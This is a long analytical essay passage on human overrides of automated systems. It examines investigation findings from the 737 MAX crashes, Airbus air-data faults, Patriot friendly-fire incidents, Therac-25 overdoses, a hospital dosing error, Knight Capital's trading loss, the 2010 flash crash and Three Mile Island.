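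The crew that crashed did look for outside information. The first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar showed, but that figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, so it was not an independent check. The radar's ground speed was better evidence because the radar system calculated it from the aircraft's movement. About three minutes before the crash, the captain also asked for an engineer, who was travelling as a passenger, to come to the cockpit. Both flights therefore had an extra person in the cockpit, but the engineer arrived late, in the middle of the emergency.

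With 66 seconds of recording left, the captain again asked the first officer to take over. Once MCAS resumed, the first officer made nose-up trim inputs of one to four seconds, while the captain's had mostly lasted three to nine. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute, on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower numbers mean nose-down. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force. KNKT's minute-by-minute account does not record the captain saying how much trim it had taken to stay level.

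After that crash, Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published instructions for stopping unwanted nose-down trim. They were in circulation when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS acted 76 seconds later. The timings come from *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB).

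This crew reached the cut-out switches 38 seconds after the first activation, at the suggestion of the first officer, who had 361 flying hours. MCAS issued its next command five seconds after the cut-out, but the stabilizer did not move. The first officer on flight 610 had more than 5,000 flying hours and nine minutes in which to act, but did not suggest the switches. Comparing two pilots proves little about experience, but the published procedure plausibly explains the difference.

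The switches had cut power to the trim motor, but the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, well nose-down, and the engines were still near take-off thrust. Over the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled back on the controls with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The first officer tried the trim wheel and said it was not working. Both pilots named the faulty sensor, the "left alpha vane", 50 seconds before the recording stopped. The captain then said "put them up", and the crew restored power to the trim motor. They made two short nose-up inputs. MCAS acted once more, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds later.

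| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first MCAS action to the end | Landed about 96 minutes after take-off | 9 min 21 s | 3 min 44 s |
| What the crew could know beforehand | New left sensor; nothing about MCAS | Logged display faults; nothing about MCAS | Instructions from Boeing and the FAA |
| Who was free to diagnose | Captain, after handing over control | First officer, between radio calls and checklists | First officer, between radio calls and helping to pull |
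| Cut-out switches | Stopped MCAS | Never used | Stopped MCAS |
| Trimming by hand | Worked | Never tried | Wheel would not turn |

How the pilots divided the work fits the outcomes of the two Lion Air flights better than time or knowledge of the drill alone. On flight 043, one pilot flew with good instruments while the other watched the trim. On flight 610, the pilot who could feel the trim moving was too busy correcting it to ask why, and the other was reading a checklist about airspeed. The crew of flight 610 never found the right switch, although they had more than twice as long as the Ethiopian crew, who crashed despite applying the drill within a minute.

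### A control that works until it is needed

Controls for overruling an automated system are usually tested in good conditions. The 737's trim wheel, for example, is easy to turn on the ground. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) describes investigators' attempts to turn it under conditions closer to those of flight 302.

The first tests used a training simulator in Addis Ababa, loaded to match the accident aircraft. With the stabilizer at 2.5 units, close to its position on the flight, pilots could barely move the trim wheel at 220 knots. At 250 and 300 knots they could not move it at all, even with two pushing. Each unit of trim takes about 15 turns of the wheel, and the Ethiopian crew needed about 40 turns. The crew was also flying faster than in any of these tests. When they switched off the electric trim, the correct airspeed display showed 332 knots,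 and it had passed the aircraft's limit of 340 by the time the first officer tried the wheel.

Tests on a Boeing rig in Seattle measured the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. It took about 9 pounds on the ground and 21 pounds at 340 knots with the aircraft in trim. With the stabilizer 1.5 units out of trim at the same speed, it took between 30 and 40 pounds, and people could turn the wheel only by using both hands, awkwardly. The rig could not go beyond 1.5 units, but flight 302 was about 2.5 units out of trim.

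The pilots had to pull back on the column to keep the nose from dropping, but pulling made the trim wheel harder to turn. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that pulling back increases the aerodynamic load on the tail, as does higher speed. Slowing down would have reduced that load, but an aircraft needs more nose-up trim at low speed. By the investigators' figures, the gap between actual and required trim would have grown to 4.3 units at 220 knots, or about 65 turns of a wheel that pilots could still barely move.

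According to AIN (2022), the US accident investigators, the NTSB, thought the crew could have avoided this position by countering MCAS with electric nose-up trim, in line with the published procedure. The NTSB thought the column forces would then have stayed controllable even after the cut-out. The recordings show that the captain was trimming nose-up until about a second before the cut-out, but stopped with the stabilizer still 2.5 units short of where it needed to be. On flight 610 the motor had moved the stabilizer 1.6 units in eight seconds. At that rate, roughly 12 more seconds on the switch would have made up the difference, if the motor could have kept up at the higher speed.

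The NTSB's argument and the wheel tests are compatible. The electric switches could both stop MCAS and undo what it had done, while the cut-out could only stop it. Once the crew had used the cut-out, they could undo MCAS's effect only with a wheel they couldn't turn. It would therefore have been better to use the switches first and then the cut-out, even though going straight to the cut-out was quicker. The captain's decision to restore power allowed MCAS to act again, but it is easier to understand given that the motor was the only thing left that might have raised the nose.

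How much blame the pilots deserve is a separate, more political dispute. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and French and American investigators both criticised it. NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. Ethiopia was judging its own national airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had designed and built the aircraft. But the pilots had a rattling control column, conflicting airspeeds and repeated ground warnings, and in those conditions it is hard to follow a procedure that depends on trimming for long enough before touching a switch. The final report's contributing factors include the lack of MCAS procedures in the training and the manual, and questions from the airline that Boeing had not answered (AeroInside, *Ethiopian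 B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*).

### What the first crew did not pass on

The crew of flight 043 saved their passengers, but the aircraft landed in Jakarta at 22:56 with the same bad sensor and took off again less than seven and a half hours later. The next crew and the engineers could learn about the flight only from the maintenance log.

The captain wrote that the airspeed and altitude displays had disagreed and that a warning light for the control column's artificial feel had come on. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer and the cut-out. FlightGlobal reports that he thought the stick shaker was a symptom of the other problems. Indonesian rules required captains to log every mechanical irregularity, so his entry was incomplete under the rules.

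The aircraft also lacked an alert that would have identified the problem. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error tied the message to an optional display that only about 20% of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not bought it. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in 2020. That judgment was arguably defensible for the pilots, because the procedure for the alert required no action from them. But KNKT found that the missing alert mattered for maintenance, because only the maintenance task for a sensor disagreement would have fixed the fault.

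The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log entries. He flushed the left air-pressure modules, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed, and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. Even a diligent search starting from the airspeed warning might have missed the sensor, because the troubleshooting guide for that warning listed replacing the sensor fifth of six repairs, after the pressure probe, the wiring and two modules, and had no step for measuring the sensor's reading.

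A fuller log entry would probably have helped. If it had recorded 96 minutes of stall warning and a stabilizer that moved by itself, the fault would have been hard to attribute to a dirty connector, and someone might have kept the aircraft on the ground. Even if the aircraft had still flown, the next captain would have known which switches had worked. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the earlier faults before flight 610 departed. The captain of flight 043 had also continued to his destination, which the investigators called "highly unusual", according to FlightGlobal. An early return to Denpasar would have made the fault harder to treat as routine.

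A veto can thus hide the fault it defeats. The flight arrived and the displays passed their tests, but only the three pilots, who had gone home, knew the most important fact about the aircraft. The same thing happened on a smaller scale during flight 610, when the captain managed a task for minutes and then handed it over without describing how he had done it.

After the Lion Air crash, the lesson did reach other pilots, but as a procedure to carry out under pressure. Boeing later changed MCAS itself. Its statement on the final report describes a version that acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never trims further than a pilot can counter with the column. These limits reduce how often pilots need to overrule the system and how much strength they need to do it.

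### Two Airbus crews and a computer they could not simply overrule

Airbus aircraft handle a false angle of attack differently. The pilot moves a sidestick, and computers determine how the control surfaces move. If the computers calculate that a stall is near, they lower the nose, and the pilot cannot simply cancel the command with the sidestick. The A321 and the A330 both have three sources of angle-of-attack data, so one bad sensor should not cause a false stall calculation.

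Two sensors failed on Lufthansa flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, one froze at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure, and the other froze at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The two wrong readings nearly agreed, which made the working sensor look like the faulty one. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German investigators, states that near 31,000 feet the co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. It lost 4,000 feet, and about a minute passed before the crew could regain control. Nobody was hurt.

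Normal sidestick movements did not end the false stall protection. According to SKYbrary's *BFU 6X014-14 Interim Report A321 en route Pamplona Spain 2014* (2015), it stopped only after the crew deliberately switched off two of the three air data units, which forced the computers into a simpler mode. In effect, the pilots overruled the computers by cutting off inputs. This is not an obvious step in a descending airliner, and the crew consulted the ground before taking it.

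The Lufthansa pilots had enough height to consult and find an obscure control. Losing 4,000 feet from 31,000 is alarming but survivable. The Ethiopian crew were 1,500 feet above the airfield when they used the cut-out switches. They had found this well-known control quickly, but were too low to work out why it was not enough. Pilots also learned about the Lufthansa fault through better channels than an airline's maintenance log. *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors* (2015) reports that by March 2015 Airbus and the European regulator had told pilots about the fault and the workaround.

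The crew of Qantas flight 72 had height but no warning. On 7 October 2008, their A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three data units began sending false spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, found that the flight control computers responded to the spikes two minutes later by pitching the aircraft down. The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) gives a total of 119 injured, including crew.

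In the two minutes before the first pitch-down, the autopilot disconnected and the cockpit filled with warning messages, most of them spurious. The pilots could tell that some data was bad, but nothing warned them of the command that would make the aircraft dive and injure people. In practice, even the most skilled crew would have had no time to prevent it. The pilots recovered the aircraft, went through a second pitch-down, and landed at Learmonth about an hour later, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Occurrence Investigation AO-2008-070 Final, A333 In-flight upset*. They prevented something much worse, but could not help people who had already hit the ceiling. The useful protection for those people was a fastened seat belt, which the ATSB recommends for the whole of any flight.

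### How much five flights can prove

The two Lion Air flights are about as closely matched as real accidents get, but they still differed in many ways. One captain knew about the sensor change and handed over control early, one crew had a third pilot from the start, and the pilots were different people. Nobody can tell from a single pair of flights which difference decided the outcome, and KNKT did not claim to. Its chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, counted nine contributing factors and said avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash, according to the Indonesian news agency Antara.

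Flight 302 is a looser match. Its sensor failed in flight with a much larger error, it took off from an airport 7,656 feet above sea level, and it was flying very fast. The Airbus flights involved different software, and both faults occurred at high altitude. These flights show how the time and controls available to a crew can vary, but they can't serve as a control group for the 737s.

Investigators also knew how each flight had ended when they went through the training records of flight 610's pilots and found critical remarks, including difficulty with manual flying and a tendency to fixate. Such remarks look worse after a crash, and their significance depends on how often they also appear in the files of pilots who land safely every day. Boeing, which had its own reason to compare the crews, pointed out in a November 2018 statement that the earlier crew had used the existing drill. The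 statement, reported by Arab News, did not mention the revised anti-stall system, which was missing from the manual.

The evidence about the successful flight, flight 043, comes partly from the crew's memory. They recalled a take-off configuration warning sounding just after they retracted the landing gear, but that warning works only when the main wheels are on the ground. If they misremembered when the alarm sounded, they may also have misremembered who noticed the trim first or how sure the captain was. The trim wheel results depend much less on memory or hindsight. The pilots in those tests knew what was wrong and which way to turn the wheel, but they still could not move it at 250 knots.

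## Investigations of vetoes that never came or came too late

Unlike the 737 pilots, who fought their aircraft to the end, the operators in the four failures below mostly let the machine carry on. A missile battery shot down a friendly aircraft, a radiation machine burned patients, a hospital gave a boy 38½ tablets instead of one, and a trading firm lost more than $460 million. Someone could have stopped each disaster at several points, and the surviving accounts are detailed enough to ask what the person at each point knew and how long they had to act.

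### One minute in a Patriot battery

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where a radar track is far more likely to be ambiguous. Hawley had worked on early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step.

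At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile system's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it heading straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

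People had missed several chances to prevent the mistake before that minute began. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world. The RAF board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent met these broad criteria. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for these missiles, but *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

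The next chance was the aircraft's transponder, which should have answered Patriot's electronic challenge and identified the Tornado as friendly. It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display, and the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no problem, but it reported only failures, so the lack of a report did not show that it had checked this Tornado.

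Patriot could also have challenged the aircraft with a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

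The crew therefore had authority and a working control, but almost no independent information. They could not tell from the lack of a transponder reply whether the target was a missile or an aircraft with a dead transponder. More time would probably have helped, since the board expected the computer to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting meant holding fire while a missile apparently flew towards them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, which acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. American investigators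 found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Accounts differ on whether the crew made the final decision to launch. Breaking Defense states that the Patriots were in automatic mode, so the crew's error would have been failing to stop a launch. The RAF summary says that the crew launched the missile, and it is probably more reliable because the board had witness statements from both countries. The difference may have mattered little in practice. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, since the crew will approve whatever the system proposes.

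### The second look that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone deliberately made a launcher ready. This design looks sound because its default state is safe.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the computers were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that no ballistic missile existed. The interceptor's own seeker searched for one and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

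The director had authority, and the standby setting prevented firing while it was on. He either did not know that turning it off would release a missile or forgot under pressure. An operator needs to know what a control will do in the system's current mode, and the commanders had made that harder by adding a manual safeguard to an automatic process.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official version, which is different. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile, and all three grew "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same threat. The centre ordered two missiles launched. The two versions are compatible if the launch order in the official summary was the order to make the launchers ready, which Hawley says was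 effectively an order to fire.

The agreement between the batteries may not have confirmed anything, because the same interference could have produced both tracks. Ding explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. In June 1980, American officers had recognized a false attack warning partly because their screens disagreed. The Patriot operators didn't have that clue, which made the error harder to see.

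Experts disagree about how much it would have helped to have better crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its users, quotes the classified Army inquiry. The inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information.

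Ding has the stronger case on the Tornado, because experience could not have repaired a transponder or supplied an air picture. But a director who knew the automatic mode well would have given a different order in the F/A-18 incident, so Hawley has the stronger case there. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

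### A machine that showed too little radiation

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that treated patients with electrons or X-rays. Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six people massive overdoses. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which relies on lawsuits and regulators' files.

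The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), passed up the first chance to prevent the Therac-25 accidents. Its earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the machine was set up wrongly. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

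Operators then got used to frequent faults. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes error messages consisting of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a minor fault the machine paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

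On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, prepared a man for electron treatment of his back. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e", and pressed return to move through the remaining entries. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. But she had typed too fast for one software routine, which had already set the beam from her first entry and did not detect the change. Another routine positioned the equipment for electrons. The software did not check that the two settings matched.

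She turned on the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, which looked like a large underdose, so she pressed "P". The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. She was outside the shielded room, with the video display unplugged and the audio monitor broken, and learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

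No operator could have prevented the first exposure, because the machine delivered it in less than a second. The operator could have vetoed the second, but she had only the machine's own reading to go on. The overdose was probably larger than the chambers that measured the dose could register, and the program did not warn operators when this happened. A working camera would have given her independent information.

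People had much longer to protect the next patient, according to Leveson and Turner's account of the following weeks. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine's calibration normal. Staff kept treating patients that day and shut the machine down for tests the next day. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. An independent firm ruled out electric shocks, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April.

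Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message. This time the intercom worked, and she went straight in when she heard a loud noise and her patient moaning. Being able to hear the room made a clear difference, although the earlier accident had presumably made her more alert as well. The second patient died within three weeks, and the first died five months after his accident.

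Hager took the machine out of service at once. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster. Hager's veto was the one that worked, but it came after the fifth overdose.

Other hospitals had come close to discovering the danger. In Marietta, Georgia, a patient told the technician in June 1985 that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was not possible. In Yakima, Washington, staff investigating a striped burn on a woman's hip X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which answered in February 1986 that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL had known of an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, since July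 1985. It had then modified the machines and claimed to have improved their safety by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima physicist later said these new safety devices were why staff had not believed there had been an overdose.

Each hospital could switch off its own machine, but the manufacturer held the information that would have justified doing so. It told each hospital that nobody else had a problem, so several related warnings looked like isolated, unexplained problems.

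The older Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so an error that killed patients on the newer model was only a nuisance. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students used it, because the students edited the settings in unusual ways. Comparing the two machines gives stronger evidence of how better hardware would have changed the outcome than any judgement of how alert the operators should have been. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson found that software still often replaced hardware safeguards of this kind.

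### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California's children's hospital in San Francisco swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, interviewed those involved and reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). Unlike the Patriot crew, the staff had time to ask questions, and several had the authority to stop the order.

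The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 193 milligrams. The nearest tablet contained 160. The hospital's rules did not let the pharmacist round the dose by that much, so he asked the doctor to enter a new order for 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram. The computer therefore calculated

$$160 \times 38.6 = 6{,}176\ \text{mg} \approx 38.6\ \text{tablets}$$

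The doctor dismissed a dose warning, as doctors do with most such warnings. It looked much like the ones for trivial deviations. The pharmacist dismissed a warning too. He had asked for 160, and the order contained that number. His request for a correction was a careful step, but it made the wrong order look as if two people had already settled it.

A dispensing robot then packed the tablets as ordered. The nurse found the quantity strange, but she scanned the packages and the computer confirmed that they matched the order. She was working on an unfamiliar ward, and stopping to ask would have put her further behind. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the dose. The boy took all the tablets. He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

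The robot and the barcode scanner correctly confirmed that the tablets matched the order, but they could not check whether the order was sensible. The nurse took a successful scan as evidence that the dose was right. The doctor and the pharmacist could each rely on the other to catch an error, and the nurse relied on both of them and on the machines. By the time the order reached her, it had passed so many checks that her doubt seemed more likely to be wrong than the order.

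Yet the heap of tablets in front of her was better evidence than the number the others had seen on a screen. The missing condition was more a reason to take that evidence seriously than the information itself, because everything around her rewarded going ahead.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. The main source on its collapse is an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued when Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The order sets out the regulator's case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but the sequence of events is based largely on system records.

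In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server the flag still started Power Peg. A change in 2005 had broken the check that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so it would keep buying or selling indefinitely.

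The first warnings came on 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the order router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody had the job of checking them and acting before the market opened. A Citigroup trader who entered a mistaken order in 2022 at least got a pop-up warning, which could be dismissed.

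In about 45 minutes after trading began at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see large positions building up almost immediately. But the account that held them was not connected to any limit that would block further orders, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading.

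They suspected the new software, so they first tried to fix the problem by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the old code, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The losses eventually exceeded $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

Knight's staff had the authority and a very strong incentive to act, but no working control to stop the router, so they had to repair it. A repair requires a correct diagnosis, while an operator can stop a system knowing only that something is wrong. In the time inequality, a stop switch would have removed most of the time needed to understand the fault, though it would have delayed some customer orders.

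### The five-second pause of 2010

Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, an automatic control stopped a market without waiting for a person to decide. American share prices fell sharply within minutes that day, in what became known as the flash crash. A large sell order in a futures contract based on the S&P 500 index had arrived when traders were already nervous. As buyers withdrew, automated traders rapidly sold contracts to one another and prices kept falling.

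At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that further trades could set off a cascade of falling prices, and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared, according to a joint report published that September by the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

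Five seconds was far too short for a person to work out what was happening in the market, but it was long enough to interrupt the cycle of automated selling and let traders and their programs place new orders. The recovery that followed gave people time to think. No one had to notice the problem first, because the exchange's engineers had chosen the stopping condition in advance.

Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the pause. The pause stopped trading only in the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling. Some traded for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

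The same approach would have suited Knight. The SEC noted that the firm had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The router took in 212 customer orders and sent out millions, so even a crude limit would have tripped long before a technician could have found the cause. Choosing a limit is harder for a Patriot battery, because an automatic refusal to fire could leave the crew undefended.

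### Whether one more reviewer would have helped

A natural response to a missed veto is to add another person. If four reviewers work independently and each misses 10% of errors, all four will miss only 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But the chance that every reviewer misses an error is really

$$P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2) \times P(M_4 \mid M_1, M_2, M_3)$$

where each term is the chance of a miss given that everyone before has missed the error too. Suppose the first reviewer still misses 10%, but the others relax because someone has already approved the case, and each then misses half of what reaches them. The chance of a miss rises to 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1 in 80. That is 125 times as high with the same number of people. These figures are invented, but San Francisco shows how the later terms grow. The robot's term was 100%, since it could not detect a wrong dose at all.

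A fifth person in San Francisco who saw the same approvals would probably have added little. Someone who calculated the dose from the boy's weight before looking at the order would have found the error in seconds. A limit that blocked absurd doses would have been even more reliable, though a hospital that treats rare diseases needs some way to order unusual doses.

At Tyler, a second operator at the console would have seen the same reading of 6 units and very likely agreed to proceed. Someone who could see the patient would probably have prevented the second exposure. The most valuable reviewer would have been someone outside the hospital who compared reports from all the hospitals, since the accidents in Georgia, Ontario and Washington came before those in Texas.

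According to the SEC, Knight did not have a second technician check the installation. A second technician could have prevented the episode by comparing the eight servers before trading began. After that, another technician would have added another theory about the fault but would still have had no way to stop the router.

After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. Its controllers added a different source of information because they had a wider view of the air than an isolated battery. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. This extra review might have saved the Tornado only if the battery had had a working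 connection and received an answer within the minute.

### What accident inquiries miss

These accounts start from an accident and work backwards, so they include few of the days when people in similar positions succeeded. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, gives some idea of what the Patriot accounts leave out. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the war, around 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, and the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did.

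The two shootings were 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, which Hawley calls an unacceptable rate. They were also 2 in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. The rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Neither rate measures how often a crew saw a false threat and held fire. Without that number, we can't tell whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were unusually quick to fire or whether most crews would have done the same given the same symbol and the same minute to decide.

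The Tyler operator had a similar history. Her hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first serious accident there. Investigators focus on the one keystroke that preceded an injury, but she had pressed "P" after many earlier faults with no consequence worse than inconvenience, and each time refusing to proceed would have delayed a patient's treatment.

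Investigators also choose how far back to look, which affects who gets the blame. Ding argues that military boards of inquiry, usually staffed by operators reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials, tend to avoid examining how a system was designed. After the F/A-18's loss, the Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, although Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considered the recommendation an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew that the missile was heading for a Navy jet, but he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

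## Investigations of vetoes that caused the harm

In some cases the automated system was right and a person overruled it, so the question for investigators is why someone intervened, rather than why nobody did. This happened at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in an airliner over southern Germany, in the control room of a Canadian pipeline company and at a bank in London. The London trader may simply have clicked through a warning, but the others had reasons that would usually have been sound.

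### The rising water level at Three Mile Island

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island heated water that had to stay under high pressure to keep from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, normally about half full of water with steam above it, kept the pressure up. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later. Its fuel kept giving off heat and still needed cooling. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer had opened correctly to let off pressure, but it then stuck open and drained cooling water for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

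Two minutes into the accident, as the pressure fell, two emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission concluded in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

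Frederick cut the flow because the level in the pressurizer was rising fast. He told the commission he thought that "we were soon going to have a solid system", meaning one full of water, with no cushion of steam. He had been trained to prevent this, because a solid system makes pressure hard to control and can damage the plant. At first the level was rising partly because the pumps were adding water faster than it was escaping through the valve. About a minute later, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge was probably still accurate, but a high level in the pressurizer no longer meant that the reactor had enough water, and the operators responded to it by draining off more.

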